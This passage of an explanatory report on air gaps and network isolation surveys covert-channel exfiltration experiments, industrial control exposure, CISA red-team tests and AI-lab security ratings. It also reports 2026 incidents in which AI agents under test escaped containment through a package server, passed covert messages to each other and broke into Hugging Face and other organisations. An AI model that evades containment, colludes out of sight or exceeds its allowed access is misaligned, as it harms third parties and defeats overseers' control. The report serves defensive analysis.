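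- **Light.** In *LED-it-GO* (2017), malware flickered the small light that shows hard-disk activity. A light sensor in direct view could receive up to 4,000 bits per second, while ordinary cameras were far slower. The team also filmed the light through a window from a drone.
- **Mains current.** In *PowerHammer* (2018), changes in the processor's workload altered the current in the building's wiring. A sensor on the cable that fed the computer received 1,000 bits per second, but at the building's main electrical panel the rate dropped to 10.

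In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used sound to send data from a computer to a smartwatch on the user's wrist. The computer played two tones at around 19 kilohertz, too high for most adults to hear, one for zero and the other for one. The watch recorded them through its microphone. Guri reports transmission over more than six metres at up to 50 bits per second.

The measurements suggest more modest performance. At 5 bits per second, a laptop's message arrived without errors at every distance up to nine metres. At 50 bits per second, about one bit in eight was wrong at six metres and every bit was wrong at eight, but there were no errors at nine. The higher error rates are all multiples of one in 24, as one would expect if each came from a single 24-bit message. So little data can show that the channel works, but not how reliably. The signal weakened greatly when the watch wearer's body was in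 the way. The attacker also has to infect both the isolated computer and a watch that somebody then wears into the room.

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes the newest of these channels, which is slower still. The researchers used malware to control the power supply or state of devices on a computer's USB ports. When an employee charged a phone from the computer, the phone's charging status changed with each bit, at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. A mouse's light, which an observer or camera could watch, carried 1 bit per second. The researchers also picked up radio signals, but only with the antenna touching the cable. The malware needed administrator permissions, and its activity could trigger notifications on the screen or interrupt the mouse, so the researchers expect an attacker to wait until nobody is at the desk.

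If everyone obeyed, the rule against phones in secure rooms would block the phone version of SPECTER, and the same rule for watches would block SmartAttack. Guri's most effective remedy is to remove the speakers and microphones from isolated computers. These precautions are cheap compared with shielding a room against radio.

### A key or an archive

The danger of a slow channel depends on what the attacker wants to send. Many signing keys, including those that control ether, are 256 bits long, so sending one at 1 bit per second takes a little over four minutes. A one-gigabyte archive contains 8 billion bits and takes about 93 days to send, even at 1,000 bits per second.

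| Experiment | Path and greatest reported distance | Best reported rate | 256-bit key | One-gigabyte archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper | Heat, 40 centimetres | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114,000 years |
| SPECTER | Visible changes in a mouse, direct view | 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250 years |
| SmartAttack | Sound, more than 6 metres | 50 bits per second | 5 seconds | 5 years |
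| AirHopper | Radio, 7 metres | 480 bits per second | Half a second | 6 months |
| PowerHammer | Mains current, sensor on the computer's supply cable | 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 93 days |
| LED-it-GO | Light, direct view of the computer | 4,000 bits per second | Less than a tenth of a second | 23 days |

These times assume the best rate with no errors or interruptions, and that rate is seldom reached at the greatest distance. An attacker who could transmit for only eight hours a night would need about nine months instead of 93 days. In that time, somebody is likely to move the computer, replace it or notice the receiver.

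A key therefore needs a different defence from an archive. Making a channel ten times slower might save the archive, but would only turn four minutes into 43 for the key. The key is safer in a hardware module that never releases it. (For large files the slow rates favour the defender, which is the idea behind egress limits.)

### Why known attackers use ordinary routes

Laboratory experiments have shown that data can cross an air gap as heat, sound or light, but ESET found no publicly analysed case of malware that did so outside a laboratory. It mentions unconfirmed reports. In 2013, for example, the security consultant Dragos Ruiu reported that infected computers in his office seemed to be communicating by sound, but other specialists who examined his data found nothing unusual.

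The simplest explanation is that attackers rarely need such a channel. Every experiment with malware starts with the malware already in place, but in a real attack somebody has to bring it in. If it came in on a USB drive, the attacker can usually get stolen files out the same way, without a receiver nearby. An employee who carries a full 64-gigabyte drive across the gap once a day moves an average of nearly 6 million bits per second, about 1,500 times the best rate in the table.

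An exotic channel becomes useful when malware can get in but files cannot easily get out. Examples are a network that receives data through a one-way gateway and forbids outgoing drives, and a computer that was already infected when the supplier delivered it.

Attacks that send data out of an isolated computer as sound or light could go unreported, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Such a signal may leave no record outside the isolated computer, whereas a USB drive often leaves traces on connected computers, where security companies can find them. An agency that discovered such an attack would also have reason to keep it secret.

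Spies have used emanations without malware. Peter Wright, a former officer of MI5, Britain's security service, described in his memoirs how British intelligence read the coded messages of the French embassy in London in the early 1960s. The cable that carried the coded messages also carried a faint trace of the uncoded text, so the British did not have to break the code.

Intelligence agencies have also added transmitters to equipment. In 1984 the NSA found Soviet devices in 16 typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The devices sent out the typed text by radio. *The New York Times* reported in January 2014 that the NSA had used hidden radio hardware since at least 2008 to reach computers with no internet connection. A spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user usually had to put the hardware in place, but a relay station could then communicate with it from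 as far as eight miles away. A purpose-built transmitter avoids most of the limits on speed and distance in the Ben-Gurion experiments. Like an infected drive, it depends on the people who supply, deliver and use the equipment.

ESET advises defenders to block the methods used in real attacks before spending money on defences against those that only researchers have demonstrated. For most organisations this means controlling drives, checking contractors' equipment and installing fixes promptly on isolated machines. The US government's order to shield its secure rooms against radio is consistent with this advice, because those rooms already have strict rules about drives and phones, and the states most interested in them have used radio before.

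## Surveys, scans and claims data on isolation

Attackers built the malware in ESET's review to cross real air gaps, but other system owners may only believe they have one. Inspections and internet scans roughly show how often isolation is missing. It is harder to find out whether organisations with isolation lose less, because that requires comparing them with similar organisations without it.

### Plants and their office networks

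On 25 May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's centre for responding to cyber attacks, told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his teams had never found a control network that was separate from the company's office network. They found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

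McGurk gave these figures in a spoken answer and did not say how many of the connections had a firewall. The assessments were voluntary, and some companies had called the department in because of an intrusion, so troubled networks may have been overrepresented. But companies that invite inspectors may also care more about security than those that don't. Neither bias easily explains why the teams found no separate network. If the companies had been a random sample of 300, the result would suggest that at most about 1 per cent of all companies had separated the two networks.

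### Is the industrial air gap a myth?

Byres (2013), in *The Air Gap*, used McGurk's figures to argue that the isolated industrial plant is a myth. Plants need a steady supply of files from outside, such as security fixes, corrected control programs from a consultant or a new recipe from the laboratory. Without a network cable, engineers will bring these in by USB stick, laptop or modem, which Byres considered harder to manage and just as easy to infect. He also noted that equipment makers' manuals showed no air gaps. Siemens had recommended one in a 2011 security notice but removed the advice a few months later. Byres allowed that reactor controls might be an exception. He worked for Belden, which sells industrial firewalls and so benefits when plants connect their networks.

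*Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), whose writer had the opposite interest, having just joined Waterfall Security, replied to an earlier version of his argument. It held that some of the most sensitive control systems still had true air gaps, and that elsewhere one-way gateways provided the main benefits of a gap while still letting the business read production data. Another critic, a reader commenting in Tofino Security's *SCADA Security*, objected that security people tend to presume ignorance.

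Byres wrote in *SCADA Air Gaps* that he objected only to the belief that a plant can be truly cut off from the outside world, and had nothing against firewalls or one-way gateways. In *SCADA Security*, he reported that he spent several hours looking online for security bloggers who supported air gaps and found none. That is weak evidence about plants, since bloggers may know little about the most secretive ones.

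Both sides accept that information has to get into and out of a working plant, so they disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. Byres is right that a plant still needs files after the cable is removed. But other ways of moving files are less useful to an attacker than a cable, since ESET's review found that attackers had little control over malware that crossed on a drive.

### Control devices on the open internet

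Some control devices can be reached from anywhere in the world. Security companies find them by sending short messages, in the industrial protocols these devices use, to addresses across the internet and recording which ones respond.

The results depend heavily on what each source counts. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts hosts (machines that answer), while Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counts services, and one host can run several. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) counts the different addresses that answered in a month on any of 15 protocols. *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet* (Kopriva, 2024) compares totals from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for connected devices. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* covers only one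 protocol, Modbus, and leaves out likely decoys (computers that researchers set up to attract attackers).

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopriva | May 2021 | Devices | 74,200 (Censys) or 80,800 (Shodan) |
| Censys | 2024 | Services | More than 145,000 |
| Censys | 2024 | Hosts | About 129,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025, monthly | Addresses, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
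| Comparitech | 2026 | Suspected Modbus devices | 179 |

Modbus and one other protocol made up about half of Umbelino's total, some 90,000 addresses, so his count and Comparitech's measure different things. Devices also change addresses often, so one device can be counted several times in a month. Censys sells monitoring of exposed devices, and Umbelino's employer, Bitsight, sells ratings of companies' exposure, so both companies benefit from high counts.

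Trends within one company's data are more reliable than the totals. Kopriva found that the number of exposed devices rose by about 30,000 in the three years to April 2024. Growth has slowed since then. Censys reports an increase of 4 per cent between 2024 and early 2026. On the 13 protocols that Umbelino could compare across years, exposure peaked in January 2025 and then stayed around 170,000. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four kinds of equipment that had interested Iranian hackers. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number exposed fell by 2.8 to 30.9 per cent, depending on the kind, perhaps because some owners responded to warnings.

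About 70 per cent of the hosts in Censys's 2026 count are on consumer and mobile networks. Many such devices are in pump houses, substations and remote wells, where a mobile modem may be the only practical connection. A supplier may have installed the modem without recording it, so the owner may mistakenly believe the equipment is isolated. In July 2026 CISA warned that attackers were logging in to exposed controllers, changing the passwords and cutting the devices off from their operators. Water systems had to issue boil-water notices and run equipment by hand. Incidents occurred in at least seven US states.

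The scans show that tens of thousands of control devices lack even basic isolation, but not what share of all control devices this is, because nobody knows how many exist. Many of the exposed devices control heating or lighting in ordinary buildings. The scans also miss devices that are unreachable from the internet but reachable from any office computer in the company, which is the weakness McGurk's teams kept finding.

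### What CISA's test teams found

CISA's test teams can look for that weakness from the inside. In the 2022 exercise, the team crossed the operator's internal boundaries and came within one machine of its targets, but a later test had a different result.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, describes about three months of work against another operator of critical infrastructure. The team got in through a web server where an earlier tester had left a backdoor. A firewall should have kept that server away from the internal network but did not. After about two weeks, the team controlled a server that manages logins for the operator's Windows computers. It then looked for a path to the separate network that held the control devices but did not find one. It also infected workstations that administrators used on other sensitive networks and waited several weeks for one of them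 to make contact from inside those networks, but none did.

The separation was still incomplete. The team reached a database of readings from the control devices and opened an operator's status and alarm display with a password from the user's files. It had too little time left to explore the display, and it found no way to take over the devices.

In another part of the test, the team tried to send a gigabyte of mock secrets out of the network. A proxy server probably blocked the first attempt, but the team succeeded when it split the data into 100-megabyte blocks. An egress limit therefore has to apply to the total amount of data sent, not just to the size of each transfer.

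In August 2026 CISA published the results of two simultaneous red-team tests, one at a government organisation and one at a water utility. The news report *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) emphasised that the utility had quickly isolated the first intrusions, while *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) emphasised that the red team had eventually taken over the login systems of both. The government organisation never noticed the intrusion, even while the team was reading its security staff's email to check whether it had been detected.

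WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that three of the utility's employees opened malicious messages, and that staff cut off their computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team then continued from a computer the utility had agreed to let it use. It found a readable password in a configuration file and used it to take over the login system. On one workstation it noticed a saved connection file whose name pointed to the control network. The only way into that network was through a jump server, which the team accessed with a password meant for a file-transfer service. But the jump server could not connect out to the internet, so the team's program could not report back. Running the program also set off an alert, and staff disconnected the server.

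Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes* (2026) argues that the utility's real weakness was access control, because the jump server did not require a second proof of identity. Trout sells a gateway that would require one, but does not claim the gateway would have prevented the rest of the intrusion. The block on outgoing connections was a form of isolation, and it worked after the password check had failed.

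In all four organisations, CISA's teams took over the servers that manage logins. This suggests that a boundary should not depend on those servers to decide who may cross it. The results can't be used to estimate a general failure rate, because the organisations volunteered and CISA chose which results to publish.

### Why case reports cannot measure the benefit

Investigators blamed poor internal separation for much of the damage at Equifax and Ireland's health service. Their reports cannot show how much separation reduces losses in general, because each covers a single victim after a breach, with no comparison group. If an intruder gives up at an internal firewall, nobody commissions a report, and the company may never learn of the attempt.

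The invented figures below describe 10,000 companies in a country where dividing a network has no effect on the chance of a serious breach.

| Network | Companies | Serious breaches in a year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9,000 | 90 | 1 per cent |
| Divided | 1,000 | 10 | 1 per cent |

Investigators would find a flat network in 90 of the 100 breaches, and they might well name it as the leading cause. If dividing a network halved the risk, the divided companies would have five breaches instead of ten, and flat networks would account for 90 of 95 breaches, or about 95 per cent. A reader could hardly tell the two cases apart from the breach reports alone. They would also need to know how many companies without a breach have flat networks.

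Companies of that kind rarely appear in public records, but CISA and USCG (2025) describe one, a critical infrastructure organisation that invited CISA and the US Coast Guard to search its network. The agencies could connect to the control network from an ordinary office account, and many workstations shared administrator accounts whose passwords were stored in readable files. They found no sign of an intruder, but the organisation's logs were too limited to rule one out.

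### Insurance claims and ransomware records

Insurers have some of the missing comparison data, because they ask customers about their security and later learn which ones make claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Automated hardening had the strongest association with fewer incidents. It means setting up every machine to a secure standard, for instance by switching off services the machine doesn't need. Clients that did this were about six times less likely to have had an incident.

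Hardening overlaps with isolation because it removes paths, but this result does not show the separate effect of dividing a network. Companies that harden their machines automatically probably also have better staff, who would reduce losses in other ways. Marsh, which also sells security advice, relied on its clients' own answers, and both McGurk's teams and CISA's found that a boundary on paper may not exist in practice. Counting flat networks as divided would make division look less useful than it is.

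Other datasets leave out companies that recovered on their own. Cambridge Judge Business School (2022) analysed ransomware cases in which attackers demanded $249 million and victims paid $148 million. The data covers only companies that sought professional help, so it omits any company that restored its files from a backup and told nobody.

The best figures on backups come from *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues. It uses records of 481 ransomware attacks from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims to model together whether victims paid and how much. Victims with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay, according to GÉANT's *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims*. Among victims who paid, those whose data had also been stolen paid 5.5 times as much, and those with insurance paid 2.8 times as much. Neither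 data theft nor insurance changed how often victims paid.

This bears on isolation because ransomware attackers usually try to encrypt or delete backups too, and they cannot reach a copy that is offline. Differences in how well the victims were run are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large, and a victim with working backups has an obvious reason not to pay, since it doesn't need the attacker's key. But Meurs and colleagues measured whether a backup was recoverable, not whether it was isolated, and connected backups sometimes survive by luck while offline ones are sometimes old or damaged. Refusing to pay also doesn't prevent other losses, such as weeks without working systems, and a backup doesn't stop attackers from publishing stolen data.

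Police records also have gaps. University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), a summary of Meurs's doctoral thesis, notes that small companies seldom report attacks. It puts the yearly risk for companies with more than 250 employees at 1.3 per cent. Computer Weekly gives an average cost of about €514,000 per attack, or €2.1 million when the attackers also stole data. Multiplying the risk by the average cost gives an expected loss of about €6,700 a year. A large company would probably lose more than the average victim, but even the average for attacks with data theft gives only about €27,000. On these numbers, few companies would rebuild their networks because of ransomware alone.

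### A trial of network separation

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. An insurer or government could offer to pay to divide companies' networks, and choose by lot which applicants get the work now and which wait several years. Testers would check every year that the boundaries still existed, and the organisers would record intrusions and losses in both groups. Because chance decided who went first, good staff and large budgets would be about equally common in the two groups.

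The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in yearly risk from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If separation halved the Dutch risk from 1.3 to 0.65 per cent, each group in the trial would need about 3,600 large companies for one year, or about 1,200 for three years. But separation mainly limits how far an intruder gets, so the trial should also measure the size of losses. That would take many more companies, because a few very large losses make up much of the total.

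Such a trial would be expensive, and the people paying for it would not be the ones who benefit. Companies are reluctant to disclose their losses or their network plans, and an insurer that learned which defences work could profit by keeping the answer to itself. The owners of the most valuable systems would also refuse to have protection assigned at random.

A cheaper study could compare losses at organisations just above and just below a legal size threshold. The EU's NIS2 directive imposes security duties on medium-sized and large organisations in certain industries, but exempts most of those with fewer than 50 employees. Censys mentions NIS2 as one possible reason why Europe's share of exposed control devices fell from 36.5 to 32 per cent between 2024 and early 2026, but adds that its data cannot establish the cause. The directive also requires many measures at once, so even a clear drop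 in losses would not show how much isolation contributed.

Either study would mostly measure protection against common criminals, who can move on to an easier victim. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank, by contrast, waited a year for one target. Too few institutions have such determined enemies for a trial to be possible, so these institutions have to rely on theory, tests and the histories of particular attacks.

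## Security failures and security reviews at AI companies

AI companies also have determined enemies. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so individual incidents are the best evidence of how well they isolate their systems. The most fully documented incident began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when AI models the company was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. OpenAI had reason to present itself well in the technical report it later published, but it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and many of the facts it disclosed are embarrassing.

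### What OpenAI expected the boundary to do

The tests measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, each able to operate a computer and work through a task in many steps. It had switched off the safeguards in its customers' versions because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. This left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

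Network rules kept the agents from connecting directly to the internet. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. Agents left the environment through this server. OpenAI called the environment isolated, but in practice it was a segmented network that allowed the agents to connect to one machine with internet access.

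Many tests also used the same credential to log in to the server. Agents used that credential to leave messages for one another, which required no exploit. Agents in tests that OpenAI intended to keep separate could therefore share discoveries, which is the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in shared mechanisms.

The tasks gave agents a reason to try to get past the boundary. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this unsolved group. In May, agents in training had begun probing the server when a task required files they had no permitted way to reach. OpenAI concluded that the agents in the July tests were looking for answers online. Their behaviour resembles that of employees who bypass an air gap because it stops them from doing their work.

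### The warnings and the restart

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents misusing the package server | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
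| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new tests and reported the flaw to the software's maker |
| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed the security tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
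| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server | Investigated, then stopped the active tests |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched some stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |

By 27 June staff knew that agents were using the server in unintended ways. The alert may have seemed harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. Guards at Y-12 similarly took the activists' hammering for maintenance work.

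The decision to resume on 7 July probably mattered more. Staff had closed the flaw they knew about, but the agents could still use a server with an internet connection. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and later exploited another flaw that nobody had known about. Anderson's panel had called this kind of patching futile in 1972. Keeping the tests paused until the server had no outside connection would have delayed research, but it would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

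### Damage and repairs

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. They also gained administrator-level access to one group of machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. They went from a single machine to control over parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed. A Hugging Face employee told her that the agent had only simulated its destructive cloud commands. By late July OpenAI had also counted four accounts, each at a different online service, that its models had broken into.

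OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data, but it did affect the company's research network. On 19 July, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to regain administrator control of the package server. They then moved beyond the server and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found evidence of the leftover key, whereas Microsoft's investigators had only suspected that a key was left in a crash file.

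OpenAI removed the package server from the test environment, cut most outside connections and locked away the weights of the models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. High-risk tests are no longer allowed internet access, even indirect access, and two independent sets of network controls enforce this. Some tests are still allowed to use a service that supplies cached web content, so there is still a permitted path to guard. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

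OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says the present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company designed the system knowing what had happened. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they did not act on the alert on 27 June.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to escape it first.

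Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

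The number of incidents therefore depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Anthropic could report four break-ins, about 141,000 tests with possible internet access, or 9.2 million transcripts with something worth checking. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) states that the models had unintended access 141,006 times, but Anthropic says only that they could have had it. The figure of four also depends on Anthropic's judgement of what is serious and on a review by one of its own models.

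Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the UK incident, unlike the other three, the model had been deliberately given internet access by the institute. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had resumed testing under new rules by 1 September.

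Anthropic's failure was the simpler of the two. OpenAI had a real boundary with a weak point, while Anthropic relied on a boundary that did not exist, like the owners of control devices who don't know about a supplier's modem. Anyone could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. The earliest known break-in was in January, so the problem went unnoticed for about six months.

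### Thefts and leaks by people

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by an employee, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. US prosecutors said that from 2022 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. He first copied the text into a notes program on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google began to investigate him only after he uploaded more files in December 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

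Ding took designs, not model weights. He used access that Google had given him for his job, so an air gap around the company would not have stopped him. Narrower access might have reduced what he could take, and a limit on copying might have revealed the uploads sooner.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their research. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that the hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. If the report is right, the separation between the forum and the model systems held. But research ideas can be as useful to a rival as model weights, and employees often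 discuss them on ordinary office systems.

Model weights can leak without an intrusion once a company has given them to outsiders. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

Contractors also got unauthorised use of Anthropic's models without taking any weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few people at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned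 about the access path from an outside tip in April 2026, after it had been open for several weeks, and closed it within a day. The case resembles DigiNotar, where the intruder used the keys without holding a copy.

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, CBS News reports in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). The break-in is evidence that a small team with a commercial model can break into an AI company, but not that it could reach the model weights, which may be behind further boundaries.

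### Security ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. A company at SL3 can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people and notes that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

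Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a good reason to doubt the exact level. An outsider can read policies and interview people, but CISA's teams had to test boundaries from inside to find out whether those boundaries held.

The objection is weaker against the main finding, because Anthropic has conceded much the same. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the company's security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. The report put sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of unknown flaws, "out of scope" for the current safeguards. This means Anthropic does not claim that these safeguards would stop such attackers, though they might slow some down. The company added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

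Anthropic had narrowed its promise before. Its security standard for more capable models originally covered attacks by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised, a group that would include a spy like Klaus Fuchs. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

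Earlier assessments also found poor security. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at leading developers and found what The Washington Times (2024) called "pitiful" security. In 2025 a report by the firm's founders described every AI data centre as vulnerable to Chinese espionage (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Both reports come from one small group, so neither independently confirms the other, but they show that the companies had public warnings more than two years before the latest ratings.

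To improve security, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see, Rosen told the *Financial Times*. These steps could slow the development of new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the law should oblige the companies to do more. OpenAI now asks governments to require developers to secure their systems (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Both companies have also recruited from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

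### Thefts that nobody has noticed

None of these accounts describes a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a foreign state, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. If spies copied a company's weights on three occasions, and the company had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each theft, it would miss all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The real chance is unknown. It cannot be close to certainty at Anthropic, because the company's automated monitoring does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, as ai.rud.is (2026) points out in a review of the August report.

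The ratings estimate how hard a theft would be, so they cannot show whether one has occurred. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic look bad partly because they searched their records and published what they found. A developer that has reported no escapes may have better boundaries, or it may not have searched its records.

The theft of a model is also harder to detect than the theft of a signing key. Microsoft learned that someone had its key because the hackers had to use it on Microsoft's servers, where a customer's logs recorded the activity. A state that had copied a model's weights could run them on its own computers and never connect to the developer's servers again.

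## Which isolation measures can protect AI systems

A developer may never learn that a state has copied its model, so it has to stop the weights from leaving its systems. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, which helps because moving that much data takes time.

### Five levels and 38 routes

The scale used in the recent ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report lists 38 routes to a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, reading stray signals from a computer, and staging an armed break-in. RAND included a route if it found a real attack of that kind or if enough experts vouched for it.

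The experts then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level where the matching attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of isolation at this level | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls on sensitive files | Not specified |
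| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights; software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard | Two |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in use by customers | Eight |

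An air gap blocks many digital routes of attack but does little about bribery or a chip altered in the factory. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. If a company guards its weights perfectly on one network but forgets to protect a second copy elsewhere, a thief can steal that copy instead.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 with 2024 technology.

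### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top level into requirements that a company could follow. It published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The acknowledgements include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

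The main intended user is a company whose models can almost do AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more to its owner for research than as a product. If they are right, withholding it from customers would cost the company less than withholding a model does today.

The design puts one boundary inside another. The outer one surrounds the whole SL5 network, which has no connection to any external network. The network can span several sites, including offices in a city, but every site must follow the relevant parts of the US government's rules for secure rooms. Data travelling between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different maker, so a flaw or hidden backdoor in one does not expose the data.

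The inner boundaries surround "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff who need to move more data than the outgoing limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives.

A researcher who wants to run a program on the weights would work roughly like this:

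1. The researcher writes the program on the outer network.
2. The company tests the program and adds a cryptographic signature.
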